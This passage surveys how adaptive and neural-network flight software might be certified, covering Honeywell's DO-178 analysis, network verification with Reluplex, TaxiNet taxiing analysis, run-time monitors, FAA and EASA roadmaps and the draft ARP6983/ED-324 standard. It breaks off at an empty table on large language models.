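Jacklin had checked adaptive controllers against 25 broad topics drawn from DO-178B. The FAA then sponsored a more detailed study, in which NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive technology and Honeywell, under a subcontract, analysed the individual objectives. Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013) published Honeywell's part as a NASA contractor report, *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, and the FAA published both parts together in 2016.

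Wilkinson and colleagues avoid calling adaptive systems in general deterministic or non-deterministic, because both terms are hard to define. But they consider their example controller deterministic once engineers know its starting conditions and everything it has learned.

### Choosing one controller

Whether engineers can contain a learning system's mistakes depends on what the system does. Wilkinson and colleagues compare several uses:

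| Use of learning | Protection against a bad result | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing recorded data, or planning a route in advance | People check the result before acting on it | Little, unless the system acts in real time |
| Estimating a value to improve efficiency | A permitted range and a fixed fallback value | The sudden change when the fallback takes over |
| Estimating the aircraft's properties for a controller | The same | Errors inside the range still make the controller less robust |
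| Adjusting the controller directly | Possibly none | Engineers may find no safe range and no usable backup |

Suppose the software accepts estimates between 0.8 and 1.2 and uses 1.0 when an estimate falls outside that range. If the estimate drifts to 1.21, the value in use drops by 17% in a single computing cycle. This could jolt the aircraft if the software is a flight controller, though it may not matter in a program that saves fuel.

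Honeywell concluded that no single assessment could cover all adaptive systems, so its engineers analysed one example, a flight controller that learns aboard the aircraft by comparing the actual response with an expected one. It uses newly learned values only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command, a failure or a warning from the aircraft's health-monitoring system. The engineers chose flight control partly because it had decades of research and several military applications behind it. They also wanted a design that they could model accurately on a computer so that software could analyse it.

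The example excludes gain scheduling and pretrained networks, so Honeywell's verdicts apply only to learning in flight. For a network that stops learning before flight, Langley's researchers give a shorter list of concerns. The training data must describe the intended behaviour completely and correctly, and engineers must confirm the result with independent data. They must show that the network's nonlinear behaviour is safe over the whole input range, including between test points. They must also show that they have disabled learning, so the network cannot start adapting by accident in service.

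### The objectives, table by table

DO-178 groups its objectives into numbered tables. Honeywell's appendix covers tables A-2 to A-7, with these verdicts for the example controller:

| DO-178 table | Harder than for a conventional controller | Probably no harder |
|---|---|---|
| A-2: development | Refining system requirements into software requirements and source code | Producing the object code and loading it on the flight computer |
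| A-3 to A-5: reviews of requirements, design and code | Compliance, accuracy, consistency, verifiability, traceability, and compatibility with the flight computer | Following coding and design standards, partitioning, integrating the software |
| A-6: testing | Tests with normal and abnormal inputs, and tests of the flight computer's capacity | None |
| A-7: checks on the testing | Correct test procedures, coverage of the requirements, coverage of the code | Explaining unexpected test results |

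Partitioning keeps a fault in one program from affecting others on the same computer. The appendix does not assess the tables for planning, configuration management, quality assurance or dealings with the certification authority, so it neither supports nor contradicts Jacklin's view that the certification plan is harder to write.

Refining the requirements is difficult because a stability proof may stop applying along the way. Suppose a deviation x changes at exactly the rate the controller commands, and the controller commands −kx. If the controller acts continuously, the deviation dies out for any positive gain k. But a digital controller measures x, then holds its command for T seconds until the next measurement. The next deviation is therefore

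(1 − kT)x,

which shrinks only if kT is between 0 and 2. At 80 updates a second, the gain can go up to 160. If someone writes a low-level requirement for ten updates a second, perhaps to save computing time, the limit falls to 20. A controller that has learned a gain of 30 would then double the deviation at every step and reverse its direction.

The code in this example could meet its low-level requirements and pass a line-by-line review despite the error. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend discrete-time mathematical models for digital controllers, which would reveal the error. They also want engineers to check at every level that the software still has the stability proved for the system.

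Compatibility with the flight computer is harder to establish because learning can change the computer's workload. A network that adds cells, as the DCS network did, takes longer to search as it grows. Suppose that checking one cell takes 20 microseconds and the network must answer within 5 milliseconds. Searching 22 cells takes 0.44 milliseconds, but searching 250 would take the full 5 milliseconds. If the requirements cap the network at 200 cells, testers can measure a worst case of 4 milliseconds.

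Traceability has a similar problem, because links between requirements and code cannot account for behaviour that depends on past flights.

### Testing and coverage

For table A-6, testers would need cases that combine every kind of input with every state the controller might have learned, as well as abnormal inputs to expose unintended behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues think testing alone is probably inadequate to show that the object code is correct for everything the controller might do.

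The two main verdicts in table A-7, on test procedures and test results, suggest that writing a correct procedure is harder than checking the results. To write one, the tester has to predict the right output for each learned state, including states in which the controller is still learning. Comparing that prediction with the actual output and explaining any difference is then routine.

Honeywell proposes keeping statement and decision coverage to find untested code, although neither measures coverage of the learned states. It would check the paths through the program with formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. Its engineers acknowledge that this would still not be adequate for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

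The appendix also identifies difficulties with qualifying the tools. An applicant would struggle to justify trusting a program that generates adaptive code automatically, or a simulator meant to cover every operating condition. Honeywell nevertheless saw no need to change the guidance on tool qualification.

### Five safety objectives

Because DO-178 relies on other processes to get the requirements right, Honeywell wanted to settle the most important questions earlier, during system design and safety assessment. Two industry guidelines, ARP4754A and ARP4761, cover that work. Its engineers defined five safety objectives for the example controller. The right-hand column compares them with what happened on the F-15:

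| Safety objective | Proposed measures | On the F-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove during development that learning is stable and converges | Mathematical proofs, with limits on flight conditions, learned values and learning time | The attempted stability proof was inconclusive |
| Keep learning stable and convergent in operation | Range limits, the Confidence Tool, and monitors that start a recovery | The floating limiter stopped learning when a command reached its edge |
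| Let the adaptive controller act only when appropriate | Health monitoring and confidence measures | Test pilots chose when to engage it |
| Avoid harmful transients when it engages or disengages | A gradual change between controllers, and learning before engagement | A one-second blend back to conventional control worked well |
| Avoid learning from noise or drifting away from a good solution | Learning only when the aircraft's movements are informative | Dead zones limited learning, but also blocked a useful correction |

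Like the dead zones, learning before engagement has a drawback. It removes the need to shake the aircraft deliberately so that the software has data to learn from, but if damage triggers the controller, the values it learned beforehand describe the undamaged aircraft.

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that US civil regulations for airliners do not mention gain or phase margins. The rules are therefore less of an obstacle to adaptive controllers than Jacklin's concern about stability margins might suggest. They require, for example, that an aircraft return close to its trimmed speed after a disturbance and that most short-period oscillations be heavily damped. A flight test could show that an aircraft with an adaptive controller meets both requirements, but the result would apply only to the values the controller had learned by then.

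### Replacing some tests with proofs

Wilkinson and colleagues want each learned parameter to stay within a known range that engineers can verify. The simple digital controller shows why this could be more valuable than many tests. Suppose it runs ten times a second and the software keeps the gain between 2 and 15. Each step then multiplies the deviation by a number between 0.8 and −0.5, so the deviation shrinks by at least 20%. After one second, no more than 11% of it remains. This holds for every gain in the range, even if the controller learns a different one at every step.

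The proof also assumes that the control surfaces always have the same effect, but they become more effective as the aircraft speeds up, roughly in proportion to the square of its speed. At one and a half times the original speed, a gain of 15 would multiply the deviation by about −2.4 at every step. To prevent this, the engineers would have to restrict the speed range or lower the maximum gain at high speeds. Honeywell's first safety objective calls for them to state such assumptions, validate them, and have a monitor check them in flight.

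For almost every difficulty, the appendix proposes the same formal methods, such as model checking, static analysis and proving a program correct from its parts. This makes it more convincing about why the objectives are hard than about how to meet them. Tiwari's experience is another reason for caution, since some of the automatic tools could not handle models with as few as five variables.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend several layers of evidence from tests, simulation, inspection and analysis, with certifiers giving more credit to analysis than they usually do. They do not expect proofs to replace testing altogether. Formal methods could also improve the tests by generating test cases and predicting the correct results.

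### Gaps Honeywell left open

Honeywell did not have the resources to complete its analysis. Its engineers could not decide whether some DO-178C objectives posed special difficulties, and they judged several others only "possibly" no harder to meet than usual. They also had not determined whether the proposed methods would be enough to meet every objective.

Two missing techniques are especially important. Testers of ordinary software divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the software should treat alike, and test a few values from each. Nobody knew how to do this for learned states in general. It is easy for the simple controller at ten updates a second:

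| Gain | What happens to the deviation |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 10 | It shrinks without changing sign |
| Between 10 and 20 | It changes sign at every step but still shrinks |
| Above 20 | It changes sign at every step and grows |

These classes come from an exact formula with one learned number. The F-15's sigma-pi networks had many weights whose effects depended on one another and on the aircraft's motion, so engineers could not divide them into classes this way.

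The other missing technique was a measure of coverage for learned states, comparable to structural coverage for code. Without it, an applicant who had run a million simulations could not say what proportion of the controller's possible behaviour they represented. Tools were also lacking to show that the object code on the flight computer met its requirements and always finished in time. Wilkinson and colleagues recommended trying the whole approach on a real adaptive controller, such as an L1 design, and continuing through to flight tests.

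### A wider range of algorithms

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) surveyed intelligent software for Langley more broadly than Honeywell's analysis of a single controller. The researchers worked at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and at SIFT, a research company in Minneapolis. They covered two families of algorithms, adaptive control and artificial intelligence, and identified certification gaps for each approach within them. The aircraft they considered included uncrewed ones on which software would make high-level decisions that pilots normally make.

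Like the FAA study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the barrier to the need to specify and verify all behaviour in advance. An adaptive controller usually has a reference model, so engineers can at least specify the response they want, even if they don't know which weights will produce it. They may struggle to define the right decisions for software that takes over a pilot's decision-making.

Langley's earlier survey describes some techniques as harder to verify than others. Supervised learning, in which the software receives the correct answer for each example, is the easiest kind of learning to verify. Genetic algorithms create and combine candidate solutions at random and cannot guarantee a good one, so Wilkinson and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would propose them for an airliner. If engineers use a genetic algorithm only during design, however, they can check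 its solution before putting it on an aircraft. When a program rearranges its own code while running, a change that speeds up one task could make another miss its deadline.

Planning software has an advantage because a person or a separate program can check a proposed route before the aircraft follows it. If the software replans in flight, it needs a monitor to check each plan against the safety limits and a fallback in case it finds no acceptable plan.

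### Software that takes over a pilot's work

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) examines software that would replace one of an airliner's two pilots. Honeywell and SRI International did the work for NASA, and Rushby was a co-author. Much of the discussion concerns machine learning that engineers complete before flight, which Honeywell had excluded from its example.

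Alves and colleagues consider the gap in DO-178C larger for such software. Like the York group, they warn that verifying a network's code is not enough to establish what the network has learned. There may also be no conventional requirement to check the behaviour against, only a set of training examples. Proof tools could handle some large networks by 2018, but Alves and colleagues note that few networks have an independent specification to verify them against.

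Civil aviation has to consider circumstances as rare as one in a billion, and Alves and colleagues find it hard to imagine a practical training set that includes them. They therefore suggest that the aircraft check whether its current situation resembles the training data. Tiwari and colleagues developed one method for this, which draws a separate boundary around the data for each mode of flight.

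For example, suppose the training data include level flight, with the nose raised 0 to 2 degrees and almost no climb, and climbs with the nose raised 8 to 10 degrees and a climb rate of 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute. A single boundary from the lowest to the highest values would accept an aircraft with its nose raised 9 degrees that is not climbing. Separate boundaries around each group would flag this as unfamiliar, but they would not show that the software behaves well inside them, because the training examples there could still be sparse.

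### An argument supported by monitors

Alves and colleagues propose to certify these systems with assurance cases, which are like safety cases but can cover other properties too. They want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would overturn it. Each item of evidence must be strong enough to support a limited claim, such as "the tests covered all the requirements". Each higher-level claim must then follow logically from the claims below it.

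This is a demanding standard for a learned system, so they rely heavily on monitors. A simple calculation shows why. Let P_A be the probability that the main system fails when the aircraft needs it, and P_B the probability that the monitor contains any relevant fault. In the worst case, a faulty monitor misses every failure, while a fault-free one misses none. The probability of an undetected failure is therefore at most

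P_A × P_B.

The published formula multiplies P_B by itself, apparently by mistake. If P_A is one in 10,000 and P_B is one in 1,000, their product is one in ten million.

This calculation uses the probability that the monitor has any fault at all, so it does not assume that failures are independent, as multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would. Engineers can justify a low value for P_B only if the monitor is very simple, and they must avoid basing both estimates on the same mistaken assumption. The result covers only missed failures, so false alarms need a separate analysis.

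Alves and colleagues want to monitor the whole flight as well as individual functions. An independent program would compare the aircraft's behaviour with a model of "safe flight", which might require the landing gear to be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots except in an emergency. This rule is much simpler than the logic for deciding when to raise the gear. An international body could maintain the general rules, with a separate set for each type of aircraft. A pilot could override an alarm and record the disagreement, and engineers would later use the record to improve the system.

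Making the model complete is difficult. It should raise an alarm in every unsafe situation but in very few safe ones, and still be simple enough to verify. Alves and colleagues call this a daunting challenge and recommend starting with a small set of rules.

### When the software cannot hand back control

A monitor also needs a safe alternative to switch to. Existing autopilots disconnect when conditions exceed their certified abilities, leaving the pilots to take over. This safeguard is much weaker with only one pilot, who might be busy fighting a cockpit fire, so Alves and colleagues argue that the software must "never give up".

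One study gives the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying stalled the aircraft. More autonomous software could have offered to hold the pitch and thrust steady while the pilots investigated. But nobody could certify this as safe, because there is no reliably safe way to fly at high altitude without knowing the airspeed.

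They propose accepting weaker evidence in such emergencies. The software would try to land as soon as possible, and air traffic control would treat the flight as if a pilot had declared an emergency. They would allow an adaptive controller on the same basis, for example to steer with engine thrust after a loss of all hydraulics, as the crew did near Sioux City in 1989. This gives adaptive control a more realistic route onto airliners than full certification for every kind of damage. However, applicants might use the exception to avoid proving what they could prove, and the software must not enter the emergency mode by mistake.

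Alves and colleagues still consider regulators' caution about adaptive control reasonable. They link it to a crash that killed the pilot of a NASA X-15 rocket plane. The adaptive controller had not coped when one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness. In the simple digital controller, a loss that large would leave the aircraft stable but slow to recover. With a gain of 2, about 66% of a deviation would remain after one second, compared with 11% before the loss. A controller whose gain stays within the proven range can therefore still respond too slowly to save the aircraft.

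### Changing the standard, the system or the argument

The 2016 and 2018 studies both conclude that an applicant needs an explicit safety argument, which Rushby had already proposed for adaptive systems, but they differ on how to use it. Wilkinson and colleagues use the argument to derive requirements, which developers then verify under DO-178C in the usual way. They write that "no major change need be contemplated" to the regulatory framework, and mainly propose adding a method for safety cases to ARP4761.

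Alves and colleagues propose basing certification mainly on the assurance argument. They suggest writing the next versions of DO-178C and ARP4754A as templates for assurance cases. Developers could still follow prescribed steps for conventional software, but would make a specific argument for each learned component.

The difference probably comes more from the software than from the standards. Honeywell's example controller adjusts known parameters, and engineers can state the response they want. If they can prove that every permitted value is safe, DO-178C is a reasonable way to check that the code enforces the limits. Software that does a pilot's job has no comparable list of parameters, and its developers may be unable to write complete requirements. Keeping the existing standard would then leave the most important behaviour unchecked.

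Both studies also propose constraining the system. The assumption about complete specification that Bhattacharyya and colleagues identify in their survey makes constraints attractive, because engineers may be able to specify a limit even when they cannot specify all the behaviour within it. Their company later pursued this approach as part of Collins Aerospace, whose *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes monitors that detect and prevent unintended behaviour by a learned component. The aim was for the FAA to trust the monitors enough that developers could update the component without recertifying the aircraft.

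Constraints work best when an aircraft can measure whether it is within them. Software can easily check whether a gain is between 2 and 15, but it may have no independent way to check whether a vision system has interpreted a scene correctly. Alves and colleagues suggest a partial check for automated driving, which could also apply to taxiing aircraft. If a map shows a petrol station on the left, the monitor can check that the vision system reports one. A correct report shows that the system is working to some extent, but it could still miss a vehicle in its path.

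## Deep networks and present rules, 2017 to 2026

The networks that learned in flight on the F-15 were small, with at most ten inputs each in the 2006 design. Since 2017, much of NASA's research has concerned deep networks, which have several hidden layers and can take a whole camera image as input. Engineers train these networks on the ground and then freeze the weights. Agogino and 13 colleagues at Ames focused their 2024 recommendations on them.

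When a network's weights are frozen, a tester no longer needs to know the aircraft's history, but the network's size causes other difficulties. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, takes a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, as input. Testing just one high and one low value of each number in every combination would take 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ tests, so Zakrzewski's grids can't be used here.

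### Proving that a network never gives a certain answer

Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University developed the best-known alternative to testing, *Reluplex* (2017). They used it to analyse 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn. Each has 300 hidden neurons, whereas earlier verification tools could handle only 10 to 20 in a single layer.

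The neurons use a function called ReLU instead of tanh. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a neuron is either active or inactive. This makes an exact check possible, as a network with two hidden neurons shows:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose that a negative output would turn the aircraft towards the intruder, so the requirement is that y must never be negative.

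1. Choose an input box, which is the set of inputs that the guarantee will cover. Here x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Work out bounds for each neuron. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Carry the bounds through to the output. The lowest conceivable value of y is 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2.
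4. Compare the result with the requirement. A lower bound of −1 does not prove it, but the true minimum may be higher, because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs and may never reach those extremes together.
5. Split the problem at the neuron that could be active or inactive. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is active and y = 2x₂. Otherwise h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither can be negative, so the requirement holds for every input in the box.

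Splitting at all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints (unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture). Reluplex ignores the ReLU rule at first, then corrects the neurons that violate it and splits only when it has to. In practice, it could disregard many of the neurons.

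Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not change the output. Testing could not establish these results, because each covers infinitely many inputs.

These proofs cover only the network's calculation. If a faulty sensor reports a nearby intruder as distant, the network will advise "clear of conflict", as it was proved to do for distant intruders. Each proof also covers only a single piece of advice. The equations don't include how fast the aircraft can turn or what the intruder does, so they can't show whether a series of turns will keep the two apart. Engineers also have to choose which requirements to prove. Some are obvious for collision avoidance, but nobody can write a similar rule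 defining which combinations of 216,000 pixel values mean "the aircraft is left of the centre line".

### Finding properties in the network itself

Without a specification, engineers can look for regularities in the trained network and try to prove them. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) grouped similar training examples to define regions of inputs, then used Reluplex to check whether the network gave every input in a region the same answer. Two of the paper's four authors, Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu, later helped write the Ames recommendations.

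Gopinath, Păsăreanu and two other researchers extended the idea in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They looked for patterns of active and inactive neurons that imply a property of the output. In the small network above, one such rule is "if h₂ is inactive, y equals x₁ + x₂". The paper's examples include the ACAS Xu networks.

This resembles the rule extraction that Darrah and colleagues tried on DCS networks, but those rules sometimes disagreed with the network. A solver can check an inferred rule against the network, so a proved rule has no exceptions. However, a proved rule may describe something wrong that the network has learned, so a person still has to judge whether the rule is acceptable.

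### Steering by camera along a taxiway

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from Ames, Carnegie Mellon, the University of York and Boeing studied TaxiNet as part of a complete control loop. The 24-layer network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

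They did not try to prove anything about pixels. Instead, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of mistake:

1. Divide the distance into five classes and the heading into three (left, straight and right).
2. Run the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and count the answers for each true class. Of 7,035 images taken with the aircraft pointing straight, the network classed 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right.
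3. Turn the counts into probabilities, in this case 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%.
4. Combine them with simple models of the controller and the aircraft.
5. Use a probabilistic model checker, PRISM, to calculate the chance of breaking either limit within a given number of steps.

The size of the table depends on the number of classes, not on the number of weights or pixels. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps.

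The published probabilities are enough to calculate the first two steps by hand. An aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. In 39% of cases, the network's errors in estimating position or heading make the controller steer when it should not, and in 27% of all cases it turns right. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the chance that further errors make the controller turn right again, taking the heading past its limit, is 3.7%. The chance of both right turns is therefore 27% times 3.7%, or about 1%.

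That is a poor result for two steps, but it doesn't predict how a real aircraft would perform, because the model jumps between three coarse headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to use finer divisions. The calculation is more useful for showing which mistakes matter. Reading "straight" as "left" is very common but mostly recoverable. It is rarer, and much more dangerous, to read "right" as "left".

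They also tested a guard that checks each image before the controller uses the result. The guard uses rules from the property inference method, which this time describe patterns of neuron values that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures in a row it stops or goes into a safe mode.

| | All images | Images that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
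| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Distance class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| "Right" read as "left" | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Heading limit broken by the second step | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The last row comes from the same hand calculation and leaves out cases in which the system gives up. The guard improves overall accuracy only modestly, but it more than halves the risk of turning too far because it removes many of the worst mistakes.

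### What the taxiing probabilities assume

The analysis assumes that the images fairly represent what the camera will capture in service, and that the errors at each step are independent once the aircraft's position is known. The second assumption is strong, because a shadow or a wet surface can affect many images in a row.

Suppose the light is good 90% of the time, and the network makes a serious mistake on 1% of images in good light and 30% in poor light. The average rate of serious mistakes is 3.9%. If mistakes were independent, the probability of three in a row would be about 0.006%. But the light usually stays the same from one image to the next, so the true probability is about 0.27%, some 45 times higher.

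The guard has the same weakness. About 18% of images fail it, so three failures in a row would happen 0.6% of the time if failures were independent. But three photographs taken from the same spot within a second are nearly identical, so the very small chance of stopping that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated is probably too low.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and using separate probabilities for each. It analyses 20 steps in either condition and also considers changes from one to the other. This is a clear improvement, though engineers still have to know which conditions matter and collect enough images of each.

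Rare mistakes are also hard to estimate. The network did not answer "right" for any of the 2,101 images with the aircraft heading left, but with that many images, the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system to allow for limited data, but left out the mistakes they had never observed. The calculation was also too slow to get beyond four steps in two hours.

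### Counting active neurons

In 2017 Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed in *DeepXplore* to replace code coverage with neuron coverage, which was meant to show how much of a network's learned behaviour a set of tests had exercised. Neuron coverage is the proportion of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Testers can look for new inputs that activate the remaining neurons, much as they write extra tests to reach unexecuted branches in code.

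The small network with two neurons shows that a test can achieve full neuron coverage and still miss a fault. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons equal 1 and the output is 0, so this single test achieves 100% neuron coverage. If bad training changed h₁ to max(0, x₁ − x₂), the same test would still activate both neurons and give 0, so it would pass. But when both inputs are 1, the correct network gives 2 and the faulty one gives 0.

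Studies of larger networks were also discouraging. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage tended to produce test sets that revealed fewer defects. The tests also became less natural and favoured some answers over others. Neuron coverage can still show that a test set has left part of a network idle. But there is no good evidence that reaching a particular percentage makes a network safe, so neuron coverage would be a weak substitute for MC/DC at Level A.

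### Statistical analysis and run-time monitors at Ames

The 2024 recommendations include several tools from Ames. One of them, SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), belongs to the same line of work as the statistical emulator that He and colleagues fitted to simulations of an F-15 controller in 2012. It analyzes safety boundaries, which they had left for later, and checks training data, robustness and alternative network designs.

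Concentrating on boundaries can save many simulations. Suppose a single setting runs from 0 to 100 and the system becomes unsafe above some unknown value. Trying every whole number takes 101 runs, while repeatedly halving the interval takes seven runs to find the value to within 1. With many settings, the boundary is a complicated surface and there may be several boundaries, so a program can still miss a small unsafe region.

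Other tools help engineers build monitors. With FRET, they write requirements in a restricted form of English that has an exact logical meaning. Ogma then helps turn these into monitoring programs in a language called Copilot. R2U2, a separate monitor, checks properties while the system runs. For a taxiing aircraft, the monitored requirement might be "stay within 8 metres of the centre line". The monitor would need to measure that distance independently, such as by satellite navigation, because if it used TaxiNet's estimate, it would miss errors in that estimate.

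Run-time assurance combines such a monitor with a safe backup, as Simplex does. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA asks whether the engineers designed the monitor correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety.

A safe backup is easy to provide on a taxiway because it only has to stop the aircraft, though the aircraft can't reach the runway if the backup always stops it. A damaged aircraft in flight may have no safe backup, which is why Rushby objected to using Simplex after damage.

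*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, considered run-time assurance together with plans for handling failures. It still concluded that certification processes and assurance methods need significant advances before machine learning can be used safely in safety-critical systems.

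In *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (2023), Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientific adviser on AI, reported that NASA and the FAA were working together on a plan, extending to 2045, for verifying autonomous systems.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's roadmap, signed in July 2024 and released that August (FAA 2024), distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI is static in service, like NASA's pretrained networks, while learning AI keeps changing, like NASA's online-learning networks. The FAA avoided the words "offline" and "online" because readers might think they meant an internet connection.

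The FAA expects its existing regulations, which already require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, to be adequate for learned systems. The problem is the guidance for meeting those regulations. DO-178C depends on tracing each requirement down to the code, and the roadmap says that with AI "those links are broken". A designer can trace the code back to the network's weights, but not the weights back to what the aircraft needs. Alexander and colleagues made nearly the same distinction in 2007, between a network's engine and its learned rules.

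One possible replacement is a set of three "overarching properties", which the FAA developed with NASA and industry:

| Property | What the applicant must show | Difficulty with a network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs | Training examples may supply much of the statement |
| Correctness | The system does what the statement says | Proofs and tests cover only part of the behaviour |
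| Innocuity | Anything extra in the system does no harm | Nobody can point to the extra parts |

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge. A reviewer can find code that traces to no requirement in ordinary software, but in a trained network, unwanted behaviour may be spread across thousands of weights that also produce the intended behaviour.

The plan is to start with functions whose failure would do little harm, then move to more critical ones. In 2024 the FAA thought that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years. The agency also lets a manufacturer record flight data, retrain the network on the ground and issue a new version, provided that each version goes through safety assurance first. This would allow a fuel gauge or a taxiing system to improve over the years, but it would not help an aircraft adapt in flight to the sudden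 loss of a control surface.

The FAA gives lower priority to systems that learn in flight. It cannot qualify every version of such a system, so the applicant would have to show that the learning itself is safe, possibly under new regulations. The roadmap predicted that this work would remain in basic discovery for more than three years.

Some of the detailed guidance was due soon afterwards, including a draft policy memo on machine learning in late 2024 and papers on particular uses in early 2026. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page of draft aircraft certification policies listed none open for comment on any subject, though the agency may already have issued some guidance.

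### A standard that stops at Level C

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. They began with a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, much as Jacklin had for adaptive controllers in 2008. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who developed the error bounds for the fuel gauge, is the secretary of EUROCAE's working group.

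According to slides that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, the first edition would have three main limits:

- The network must learn from labelled examples.
- All learning must finish before the system enters service.
- The assurance level can be no higher than C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major".

These limits exclude every network that learned in flight on the F-15. They would also exclude a pretrained network like the one from 1999 if its failure could cause the loss of an airliner, because software that critical must meet Level A. The standard would suit a system that advises pilots or improves efficiency, but a manufacturer could not use it by itself to certify a flight-critical network.

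Progress has been slow. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own draft for comment that August, when both organisations aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate study of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, is due in June 2027.

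The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FAA in publishing guidance, but has concentrated on software that assists people or works with them. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

### Learning in flight after the F-15

Research on controllers that learn in flight has continued outside NASA. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe tests on a Cessna Citation II business jet operated by Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They call these the first flights of an online reinforcement learning controller on an aircraft of this certification class.

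At each time step, the software estimates how the aircraft is responding to its controls, then calculates the control movement that should minimise future errors in pitch and roll rate. The aircraft already had a certified experimental fly-by-wire system. The team tested the controller in stages similar to Jacklin's list of simulators, from a desktop model to the real aircraft on the ground.

The team set 15 requirements and tested 11, including sensitivity to sensor noise, stable learning during long manoeuvres and consistent behaviour under similar conditions. It did not test handling qualities, tolerance of an engine failure, resistance to turbulence, or the speed and overshoot of the response. As a partial substitute for damage, the pilots lowered the flaps or landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies. This is a sensible first test, but the change is milder than most failures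 such a controller is meant to handle, and its effects are known in advance.

Konatala and colleagues reported in June 2024 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for the national airspace. The FAA still treats learning systems as a research topic, and the draft joint standard does not allow them at any level.

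## Which recommendations carry over to larger and general-purpose models

The draft aviation standard covers networks that engineers train for one job. A large language model learns mainly by predicting text, and people then use it to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. NASA already runs such models on the ground. NASA (2026) describes AMPLIFY, a language-model platform whose first use is to help air traffic controllers find information quickly in large collections of technical documents.

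Pullum, the 2007 guidance's lead author, returned to the subject in an article written after deep learning had spread. The article cites the 2007 book, Taylor's 2005 volume and a 2010 survey by Schumann, Gupta and Liu, who had all worked on the F-15 monitors. Pullum considers many of the techniques in these works still relevant, but says the additional problems of deep learning remain unsolved. Each technique relied on some condition, so engineers can check whether a newer model meets it.

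Newer models differ from the F-15 networks in size and generality. *Using Neural Networks for Aerodynamic Parameter Modeling* (Peterson, Bond and colleagues, 1995) reported that McDonnell Douglas's networks for the F-15 took up 103 kilobytes, about a fiftieth of the tables they replaced. At four bytes per weight, that is room for about 26,000 weights. A language model with a trillion weights has roughly 40 million times as many. But a large network isn't necessarily general. TaxiNet takes a whole image as input but estimates only a distance and an angle.

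| Evidence | Condition it relied on | Large network with one job | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
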